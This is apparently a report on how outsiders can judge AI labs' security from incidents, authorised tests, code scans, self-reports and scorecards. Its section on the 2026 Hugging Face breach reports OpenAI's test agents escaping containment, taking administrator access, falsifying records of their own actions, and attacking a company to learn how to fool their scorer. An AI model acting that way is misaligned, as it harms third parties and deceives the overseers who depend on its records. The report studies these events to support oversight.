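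Outside measurement looks more promising for AI agents. The blacklists record hostile traffic coming out of an organisation's network, and an agent that escapes its test environment can produce the same kind of traffic. Transluce used this principle to find rogue agents in public records of web scans. Such traffic suggests infected computers at an ordinary company, but at a lab it may mean that agents are out of control. It is not yet known whether these small signs predict serious agent-caused breaches, as they predicted company breaches in Liu's data, but a lab could not hide them by declining to publish.

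The evidence on punishment probably applies to lab staff too, who will report less to their managers if they expect blame. Labs have similar reasons to keep quiet, and a legal duty to report may not overcome them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that compliance with mandatory reporting has sometimes been low, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works better when those who report share an interest in fixing the problem, or when the law protects them.

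## What can one well-investigated incident show about a whole lab?

A thorough investigation of a single incident can reveal a good deal about a lab's security, much more than a count of its incidents does. Investigators can separately examine factors that a count combines, such as how capable the attacker was, which controls failed, how long the lab took to notice and who made which decisions.

### What makes an incident revealing

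An incident is better evidence about a whole lab's security if the control that failed also protects other systems. A flaw in a company-wide login system exposes every system that relies on it, whereas a misconfigured server may be one engineer's mistake.

An incident is also more informative if several supposedly independent controls failed together. If three independent layers each fail 5 percent of the time, all three should fail together only once in 8,000 attempts. When they do, the layers were probably weaker than the lab believed or shared a hidden weakness.

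Other signs come from how the incident was noticed and handled. If staff had warnings and did nothing, the lab handles warnings badly, and the same people probably handle warnings about other systems. If an outsider noticed the incident first, the lab's monitoring has a gap and could miss other incidents. A slow response suggests that nobody had the authority or the tools to act sooner. If the same problem returns after a repair, the lab probably didn't understand its cause.

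Several of these signs together are stronger evidence than one, but less so if they share a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sign appears in 20 percent of incidents at well-run labs and 60 percent at badly run ones. One sign then multiplies the odds that a lab is badly run by 3, and three independent signs multiply them by 27. But one absent manager could explain a missed warning, a slow response and an outsider noticing first, in which case the three signs together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

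### How one intrusion led to a verdict on Microsoft's culture

The best model for judging a whole organization from one incident comes from outside AI. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that the US government set up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The board began with one intrusion and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

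In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group used a stolen signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that somebody has logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had planned to retire it in March 2021.

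To reach its broader verdict, the Board looked at Microsoft's decisions before and after the theft, and at what its competitors had done about the same danger. The intrusion alone didn't show that Microsoft was badly run, because US agencies considered the group highly sophisticated, and a state's hackers might get into a well-defended company.

One of those decisions came in 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing the signing keys for consumer accounts after replacing them by hand led to a major outage. It had not finished an automatic replacement system, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The Board points out that any of these measures would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. A separate coding error let a consumer key open government and business mailboxes. Such an error could happen at any company, but leaving old keys in use for two years was a choice about priorities,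 so it is better evidence about culture.

Microsoft also failed to notice the intrusion. The State Department noticed unusual activity in its mail systems on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alarm that its own staff had built went off several times. The alarm used detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. After the department called, Microsoft took another ten days to discover that the intruders were forging logins. When the Board finished its review nine months later, the company still didn't know how they had got the key.

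The comparison with other cloud providers is the strongest part of the argument. The Board interviewed the leading providers and found they had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The same hacking group had been linked to attacks on Google and others in 2009 and on the security company RSA in 2011. According to the Board, all the other major providers had since worked to improve how their systems detect and limit key theft. This shows the danger was foreseeable, because companies in the same position had foreseen it. Competitors have an interest in describing their own security favourably, so the comparison would be weaker if it rested only on their interviews.

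The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company wrote in a blog post that the key had probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised it had found no such file containing the key, and admitted this to the Board in November. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers would have believed that Microsoft had found the flaw and could fix it. This failure involved different decisions from those about keys, so it adds fairly independent evidence.

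The Board also cited two other intrusions. In 2021 the same group had entered Microsoft's network through the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had acquired, and Microsoft had not checked the laptop well enough to notice that it was compromised. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another state's hackers had got into its corporate email. These grounds are weaker because Microsoft had no direct evidence that the 2021 intrusion led to the theft of the key, and the later one was outside the Board's investigation. The last of the Board's seven grounds, that so many people depend on Microsoft, is a reason to hold the company to a high standard but isn't evidence of whether it met one.

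The Board accepted that each failing "might be understandable" on its own but based its verdict on all of them together. *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, a security expert's commentary on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls the review a well-earned rebuke and says the Board gave Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

### OpenAI had three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has more of these signs than any other public incident at an AI lab. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's 26 August technical report.

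| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test of hacking skills and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
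| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests |
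| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had three warnings before this happened. The second is perhaps excusable, since a test of hacking skills will produce activity that looks like hacking. The third is much harder to excuse, because staff knew by the evening of 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, yet the tests restarted two days later. OpenAI made repairs before the restart, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day. On 19 July agents again obtained administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

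Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says played no part in the breach. If those agents had been less active, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role. Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI in its own investigation, though, and could perhaps have identified the source itself.

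Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it responded much faster. Staff began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alert, and the company publicly disclosed the incident two days later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI therefore seems to have been better at responding to an emergency than at noticing one.

Several layers of security also failed together. The agents got past the isolation of their test environment and the limits on network access, and monitoring did not prompt anyone to stop them in time. Many kinds of research work shared this environment, so the weakness extended beyond one test. OpenAI has since tightened network access across its research clusters and concluded that no single control should be assumed fully reliable.

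OpenAI replies that its research environment isn't representative of its products. The tests ran without the safeguards that apply to customers, and when the company later ran those safeguards on records of the incident, they flagged most of the dangerous actions. This should somewhat reassure customers, but it is less reassuring for anyone worried about research secrets or unreleased models, which a lab handles in its research systems.

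The incident is also some evidence about OpenAI's defences against thieves. On 19 July the agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from an internal store. An outside intruder with similar skills and a foothold in the same environment could presumably have done the same. OpenAI says customer data was unaffected, but it doesn't say in its report whether the agents could have reached any model weights.

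### What each account of the breach left out

Some accounts made the incident look more revealing than others did. The table compares three of them. The details of OpenAI's first post come from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

| Account | What it revealed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first post, 21 July | Its own models were responsible and had been trying to solve a test | When OpenAI found out; a full list of the models; the other services affected |
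| OpenAI's technical report, 26 August | Detailed dates from April onwards; the three warnings; planned repairs | Why staff let the tests continue; what became of the May observation; the instructions given to the agents |
| METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with Redwood Research, 26 August | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and why they joined in | How good OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs were; how far the compromise went; whether it was part of a wider pattern |

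A reader of the first post alone could reasonably have seen the breach as a freak accident involving an unusually capable model. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had got into four accounts on other services. The earlier warnings, which make the breach evidence about the organisation, came out in August. OpenAI then conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

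Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions.

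According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the test's answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrects a common explanation of the breach, given in OpenAI's report, that the agents were looking for solutions to the test online.

OpenAI set the dates that METR could cover and had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its substantive claims.

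A more serious limitation is that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions the Board had asked about Microsoft. No independent party has published an assessment of why the warnings failed to reach people who could act on them. OpenAI says leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. A team had seen the messages in May, but OpenAI does not say whom that team told. Knowing this would help show whether one team made a mistake or the company had no working way to pass on such warnings.

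Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate, and the dates support this. But judging OpenAI's culture as broadly as the Board judged Microsoft would require evidence about management decisions and a comparison with other labs. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should look for root causes and test whether the planned repairs address them, which could take weeks or months. The Board's review took about seven months.

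### One contractor, four labs

The breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google during tests run by Irregular need to be interpreted differently, because one contractor's mistake caused them all.

The Next Web (2026) describes the incidents as "one story about a single point of failure" and includes the Hugging Face breach among them, but The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* and OpenAI's own account treat that breach as separate. The distinction matters because in the Hugging Face breach the agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI ran and had tried to close, whereas in Irregular's tests the internet connection was already open. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) also says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures were not equally serious.

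If a contractor leaves internet access on in the tests it runs for all its clients, careful and careless labs will both have breaches. The number at each lab will depend on how many tests it ordered and whether a fictional target happened to share a real company's name. Irregular has not published the figures needed for a fair comparison and declined to say whether other clients were affected. A lab with no reported breach may have been lucky, bought fewer tests or said nothing.

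The incidents are much stronger evidence about a practice the four labs shared. Each gave an outside company capable models to test for hacking skills, in some cases with safeguards switched off, and relied on the company to keep the models contained. None of the labs is known to have noticed the open connection while the tests were running. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for four labs missing it than for one, which suggests that labs did not yet routinely check a contractor's test environment.

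Critics regard this as careless. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* includes a similar criticism from Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec, who thought Irregular should have solved its difficulties with monitoring before selling tests.

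The labs have mostly attributed the problem to the contractor, Irregular. Meta said that Irregular had incorrectly allowed Meta's model to reach the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. OpenAI also defended the use of outside testers, calling independent testing "essential" in a statement to Axios. According to a source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on this.

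Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is writing standards for safe testing. Its head, Dan Lahav, argued that the models had done what the tests asked of them, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. That may be a fair defence of some of the models, but it strengthens the case against the testers. Testers who ask a model to break into a company should expect it to try, so they need to check its internet connection first. Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's source, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

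Irregular also argued that the disclosed cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Both are right, but for different purposes, because every breached company is a separate case when counting victims, while the cases are closer to a single observation when estimating how often labs' test environments fail. Woodward's other complaint, that nobody outside could check Irregular's account because it contained no dates and no total, is harder to answer.

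The shared cause makes it easier to compare how the labs responded, such as Anthropic's and Google's opposite decisions about disclosure. Those decisions are evidence about how open each lab is, but they don't show which would be harder to break into.

### Selection and hindsight

Even the best investigation covers an incident that somebody noticed and thought worth investigating. The Microsoft review was only the Board's third. It might never have happened if the State Department had not paid for extra logs, and the victims' prominence must have helped prompt it. A quiet theft of research secrets from a lab would probably not lead to such a review.

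Investigations at labs also currently depend on the lab's consent. OpenAI let METR investigate, and the resulting report contains embarrassing details, while no comparable document has such details about OpenAI's competitors. This doesn't show that the competitors are more secure. An investigated incident can support a judgement about the lab where it happened, but ranking labs requires similar investigations at the others.

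Hindsight is a problem even for that single judgement. Once investigators know how an incident ended, they can nearly always find an alert that somebody should have taken more seriously. The State Department's alarm had gone off falsely before, and the activity it detected in June 2023 could have been normal. If staff had ignored it, a later review would surely have listed it as a missed warning. OpenAI's staff may also have handled many harmless alerts like the one on 27 June, but OpenAI has not published how many.

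If investigators find a missed warning in 90 percent of incidents at well-run labs and 95 percent at badly run ones, finding one favours "badly run" by only 1.06 to 1, instead of the 3 to 1 in the earlier invented example.

Investigators can reduce the problem by asking what staff knew when they made a decision. This is why the restart on 7 July is stronger evidence against OpenAI than the alert on 27 June. They can also look at how the same team treated warnings that were not followed by an incident.

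A verdict based on one incident can also go out of date. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Catching an incident it already understands is easier than catching a new one, but OpenAI's monitoring has probably improved since July.

Comparing a company with its peers, as the Board did, remains the best protection against hindsight bias. Unlike in Microsoft's case, the little evidence available doesn't suggest that OpenAI did worse than its peers. OpenAI took about nine days to discover that its agents had begun breaking into Hugging Face, while Anthropic took roughly three months to discover the earliest of the three breaches it disclosed in July. Slow detection is therefore a good reason to worry about how labs monitored their agents in 2026, but not to rank OpenAI below Anthropic.

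## What other evidence is there, and does it agree with the incidents?

Besides incidents, outsiders can judge a lab by authorised tests, internet scans, the lab's own statements, scorecards and staff accounts. Test results and staff accounts mostly match the public record in showing that labs' everyday business software and suppliers are weak points. None of the sources shows much about whether anyone could steal model weights, and together they still provide too little evidence to rank the labs.

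### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In early October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup only months old, told Anthropic that it had got into the lab's internal systems while taking part in its bug bounty. The Washington Post first reported this on 26 October, based on a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in commercial software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic and many other companies use this software for sales and administration.

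Cathedral and Anthropic give different accounts of what Cathedral accessed. Cathedral lists meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held basic account records and contact details for some customers and partners. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not confirm the categories on Cathedral's list. Anthropic said Cathedral did not access source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

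Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and kept the affected software switched off until the suppliers confirmed their repairs. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) objects that detecting the intrusion didn't stop it, since Cathedral still had time to read salaries and transcripts. Without a published timeline, it is hard to tell whether the monitoring flagged the agents minutes or hours after they got in.

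The headline figure of 12 hours leaves out an earlier failure. Inc. Russia reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into the lab's own software before it turned to other companies' tools. This is modest evidence that Anthropic's software is harder to break into than its suppliers'. TechRadar instead describes the change as a switch from human researchers to AI agents. If that switch explains why the later attempt succeeded, the earlier failure is weaker evidence about Anthropic's software.

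Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating what its findings meant for national security, and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied in its report that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

Cathedral had reasons to exaggerate. It sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, investors value it at $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. On 2 November, a week after the story broke, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences too. The story also had a political side. Cathedral's founders came from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) notes that Anthropic had clashed with the administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. But Anthropic also had a reason to play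 the findings down, because it was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something serious. He said that connecting outside applications to internal systems is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers much better. His criticism is more persuasive than Cathedral's own because he doesn't seem hostile to Anthropic. In June 2026 he organised a letter from dozens of security executives supporting the company in a dispute over how dangerous a flaw in its models was (Fortune, 2026).

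### Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code

Another security startup, Hacktron AI, got into the accounts of some OpenAI employees on 25 July 2026 and used them to reach the company's internal code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of being told and paid a bounty of $6,500. Hacktron says it stopped testing as soon as it had access and did not study or download the code.

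The basic claim is credible because OpenAI thanked the researchers and later hired them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) dates the partnership to 6 November. Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, says in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the partnership followed from the company's bounty work. Hacktron therefore also gained commercially from the publicity, as Cathedral did.

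Hacktron made the access public in a post on 18 September, nearly eight weeks after it happened. So in both tests someone other than the lab told the public first, as with most publicly reported incidents.

Both tests also reached or exceeded the limits of what the lab had permitted. The bounty paid for only part of Hacktron's work because one of the systems involved was outside the programme, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). Careful testers leave such systems alone even though thieves don't, so bounties reveal more about the systems a lab has thought to include than about the ones it has overlooked.

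### What can a successful test show?

In a test, unlike in most incidents, outsiders can find out who the attacker was and roughly what resources the attack took. Hacktron's test took three people less than three days and cost under $3,000 in AI model use, not counting wages. RAND's SL2, the second-lowest of its security levels, concerns withstanding an attack by one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. An attack of about that size could therefore reach OpenAI's internal code. This doesn't show that OpenAI fails SL2, because RAND's levels apply to model weights, and OpenAI says its code repository doesn't contain any.

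Hacktron was probably a stronger attacker than its budget suggests. It describes itself as three guys with AI subscriptions, according to Infobae, but Harsh Jaiswal, the co-founder who led the work, had earlier earned bounties of $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple, according to Hacktron's profile of him. The team also used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic offers to authorised security researchers, so criminals would have to find a substitute.

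The choice of AI model also mattered. Tom's Hardware reports that the three-person team failed with Claude Opus 4.8 and succeeded with Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's defences presumably hadn't changed much between the attempts. A lab that passed a test in spring 2026 might well have failed the same test by autumn, so test results go out of date quickly.

Selection bias affects tests as much as incidents, because testers publicise their successes and hardly ever their failures. Suppose 50 teams try to break into a lab in a year and each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one gets in is 92 percent. A success would be a much worse sign for the lab if only one team had tried. Anyone interpreting a success needs to know how many teams tried and how hard.

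*OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now offers nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, about 26 times what Hacktron received. *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* (Hale, 2026) links the increase to growing worry about attacks that use AI. Higher rewards should attract more and better testers, so the number of successful tests at OpenAI could easily rise over the next year even if its defences improve.

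Infobae draws a bolder conclusion from the tests and the bugged conference room at OpenAI. It argues that each lab is in effect two companies, one that builds models under very tight security and one that pays salaries and sells licences with the same tools as any ordinary business. The intruders got into the second, and Infobae says they tried and failed to get into the first.

The idea of two companies is useful, but there is little evidence that anyone tried to reach the weights and failed. Hacktron stopped once it had proved its access, and Cathedral says it kept its own access to a minimum. Neither is known to have tried to reach the weights, so their work doesn't show that the weights were secure.

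An anonymous senior official in the Trump administration drew the opposite conclusion from Cathedral's test, saying that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. As with the forum break-in, that conclusion is reasonable for the systems the intruder entered but doesn't extend to the weights, which Anthropic says Cathedral did not touch.

The result may not distinguish Anthropic from other companies. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told TechRadar that Cathedral got in through suppliers, as attackers do everywhere. If Cathedral could have done the same at most large companies, its success shows that Anthropic's business systems had ordinary security, which is still worrying for a company with unusually valuable secrets.

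Some findings with a lab's name in the headline aren't about that lab's security. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, covers dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other systems. Researchers at Alt Security found the flaws in products from other companies, such as Amazon Web Services, and did not report a breach of Anthropic's systems.

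### One scan for fifty companies

A uniform scan avoids one problem with bounties, because the researcher applies the same test to every company, whether or not the company invited it. In November 2025 the security company Wiz, which had found DeepSeek's open database earlier that year, published a scan of the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passwords and access keys that the companies had accidentally published, including in deleted copies of code and employees' personal projects.

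Wiz found genuine leaked secrets at 65 percent of the companies. Some of them could have exposed training data or private models. Almost half of Wiz's messages warning the companies didn't reach anyone or got no reply.

These figures describe the industry far better than incident counts do, because they don't depend on a company noticing or admitting a leak. Size also mattered less than one might expect. One company with no public code and 14 members on GitHub had leaked a secret, while another with 60 public code repositories and 28 members had not.

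The scan is much less useful for judging one lab. Wiz named only a few of the affected companies, so the scan can't be used to compare OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both on the list. Google DeepMind wasn't on the list because it covers only private companies. Leaks are also so common, at a rate of 65 percent, that learning a company has leaked a secret can raise the probability that it is badly run by at most about half, for example from 20 percent to 31 percent.

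Wiz could also see only what was visible from outside the labs. A leaked key may open an important system or a forgotten experiment, and a lab with no leaks on GitHub may still protect its model weights poorly. Wiz sells tools for finding such problems, so it benefits from alarming results. However, other researchers can repeat a scan of public code more easily than they can repeat Cathedral's test.

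### What the labs say about their own security

Labs know the most about their own security and have the strongest interest in how it looks. Their main public statements about it are their safety frameworks, which describe the protections they will put in place as models become more capable.

| Lab | Commitment on security | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Applies its ASL-3 standard, in force since May 2025, against criminals, corporate spies and most insiders | The most capable states and sophisticated insiders |
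| OpenAI | Requires layered defences, restricted access and regular outside audits for models with "High" capability (2025 framework) | The controls needed for "Critical" capability |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends RAND's SL2 for some dangerous capabilities, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research (2025 framework) | Which level its systems meet now |

All three labs' frameworks base the required security on what a model can do. Anthropic, for instance, sets capability thresholds for weapons and for autonomous AI research, each with its own required level of security. This makes sense because a more dangerous model would do more harm if stolen. But it means a framework mostly describes what a lab thinks it should do, and readers can't tell from it how well the lab protects its models today.

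Anthropic comes closest to stating its current security level. Its list of attackers for ASL-3 resembles the one for RAND's SL3, except that it excludes sophisticated insiders. A later Anthropic risk report still lists measures for ASL-3 models and has a section on model weight security. These are the company's own statements, and no outside body has published a test of whether a criminal syndicate could get past the measures.

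The labs' commercial services have certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which an independent auditor checks that a company operates the controls it describes. These certifications are some evidence of orderly management, but weak evidence about whether a determined attacker could steal a model's weights, because the auditor doesn't try to break in. Many companies with these certifications have had serious breaches.

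We also have only the labs' word for other important claims. Anthropic says it tests hacking ability on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. If this is right, the agents that broke into other companies could not have reached Anthropic's secrets by the same route, and the breaches are weak evidence of how well it defends against thieves. An outside engineer could probably check the claim in a few days, and the answer would be more useful than another year of incident counts.

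Labs sometimes disclose bad news in their self-reports, which makes the reports more credible. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that an unauthorised access path had stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the path exposed Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic said it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

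This is probably the same incident as the unauthorised use of Mythos that the press reported in April 2026. According to press reports summarised by Salesforce Ben, members of a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Anthropic first said only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The later report also gives how long the path was open and how fast the company reacted. As with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the response was much faster than the detection.

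### Scorecards mostly grade what labs publish

Scorecards grade labs on their public statements. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, including one to invest in security to protect unreleased model weights. They listed criteria for each promise and checked whether the companies' public disclosures met them.

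The companies averaged 17 percent on security of model weights, compared with just over 50 percent across all the promises. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

A company scored zero if it had published nothing that met the criteria, so the study is a good measure of how open companies are about security, but not of how secure they are. A company could protect its weights very well and say nothing, and it might have a decent reason, since a detailed description of its defences could help an attacker. But some disclosures, such as the type of attacker a lab has prepared for or whether an outsider has tested its defences, would help an attacker very little. Because eleven companies scored zero, it seems likely that they kept quiet about security out of habit and had not considered whether each detail needed to be secret.

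The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Information security is not one of the index's six areas and counts mainly towards the grades for safety frameworks and governance. A lab could therefore improve its grade by publishing a better plan for existential risk, without fixing security problems such as passwords exposed on GitHub.

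Both scorecards have an advantage over incidents because they apply the same criteria to every company in the same period. They would be much more informative about security if the criteria included the results of outside tests.

### What insiders have said

Employees can see weaknesses that have not led to an incident. The best-known warning from an employee is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo to OpenAI's board. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key research secrets from foreign actors.

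OpenAI told The New York Times that it disagreed with Aschenbrenner's description of its security, and that it had dealt with the forum break-in and told its board about it before he joined. But Aschenbrenner said in the interview that he took the memo to board members after a major security incident that occurred while he worked there. If both accounts are accurate, he was talking about a different incident, which has never become public.

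The internal warnings that Reuters reported in 2026 support his general complaint and are more specific. Hacktron's test fits the warnings about wide access and the shared code repository, because a few employees' accounts were enough to reach internal code. The test does not contradict OpenAI's reply that it keeps its most sensitive projects elsewhere.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly accused the company of handling dangerous technology irresponsibly. According to 凤凰网, one of his complaints was that it relied on conventional commercial software. He wrote that a project like this should not be launched from a private company's Slack. Within weeks, Cathedral got in through commercial software and, by its own account, read Slack messages.

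Coxon was a researcher, not a member of the security staff, and his complaint was mainly about the risks of building advanced AI at all. The State of AI reports that he had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety, and that he told the Wall Street Journal its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Anthropic's statement on Cathedral's test partly answers his point about software, since it says that the way in through business tools did not lead to code or weights.

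Insiders who talk to reporters are a biased sample too, because people who are satisfied with a lab's security have little reason to come forward, and those who leave in anger may exaggerate. An engineer may also see one badly protected system without knowing about others that are well protected. Insiders' claims are most convincing when they are specific enough for someone else to check, as the claims about OpenAI's repository and Anthropic's software were.

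### Comparing three labs

The table puts these sources next to the public record. A dash means that there is no comparable evidence.

| Source | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record (15 rows) | 8, one shared with Anthropic | 4, one shared with OpenAI | 2, for Google as a whole |
| Authorised tests in 2026 | Hacktron reached internal code | Cathedral reached sales, personnel and IT systems | — |
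| Wiz's scan | On the list, result not published | On the list, result not published | Not on the list |
| White House commitments, overall score | 83%, the highest | Lower than 83% | Lower than 83% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Insiders | Aschenbrenner, and Reuters' five sources | Coxon | — |

The sources agree most about suppliers and business systems. At Anthropic, the unauthorised use of Mythos, the breaches in Irregular's test environments, Cathedral's test and Coxon's criticism all concern things the company had bought or borrowed from others. Cathedral and Coxon had different motives from the reporters and the lab, so they are unlikely to share all the same biases. At OpenAI, the loss of data through Mixpanel and Hacktron's test suggest a similar problem. OpenAI seems to agree, since Zhang says the new partnership will prioritise connections with outside services.

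The labs compare differently on the scorecards than in the public record. OpenAI has the most incidents but the highest score on the White House commitments, while Google has the fewest incidents but the lowest grade of the three on the AI Safety Index. Openness could explain much of this difference. A lab that publishes a lot gains points on a scorecard and also adds incidents to the public record, so the two measures would tend to conflict even if all three labs were equally secure.

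Beyond that, there is too little data to tell whether the other evidence agrees with the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one published test, but different teams tested different systems, so the results can't show which lab is easier to break into. Even if two sources ranked the three labs identically, that would be weak evidence, because two random rankings of three labs match one time in six. No outsider has published a serious attempt to steal model weights from any of the three, so there are no results to compare on that question.

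## What must labs disclose, and what escapes the rules?

The laws written for AI labs mostly require them to report incidents to regulators in confidence. The laws that require public disclosure cover stolen personal data and events that matter to investors. In the United States, a privately owned lab could lose its model weights, or find that its agent had broken into another company, and have no clear duty to tell the public as long as nobody was hurt.

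The table compares the main rules. A dash means that the detail isn't firmly established.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's emergency services office, or another authority in urgent cases | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
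| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | — |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | — | A state agency | — |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing as a rule |
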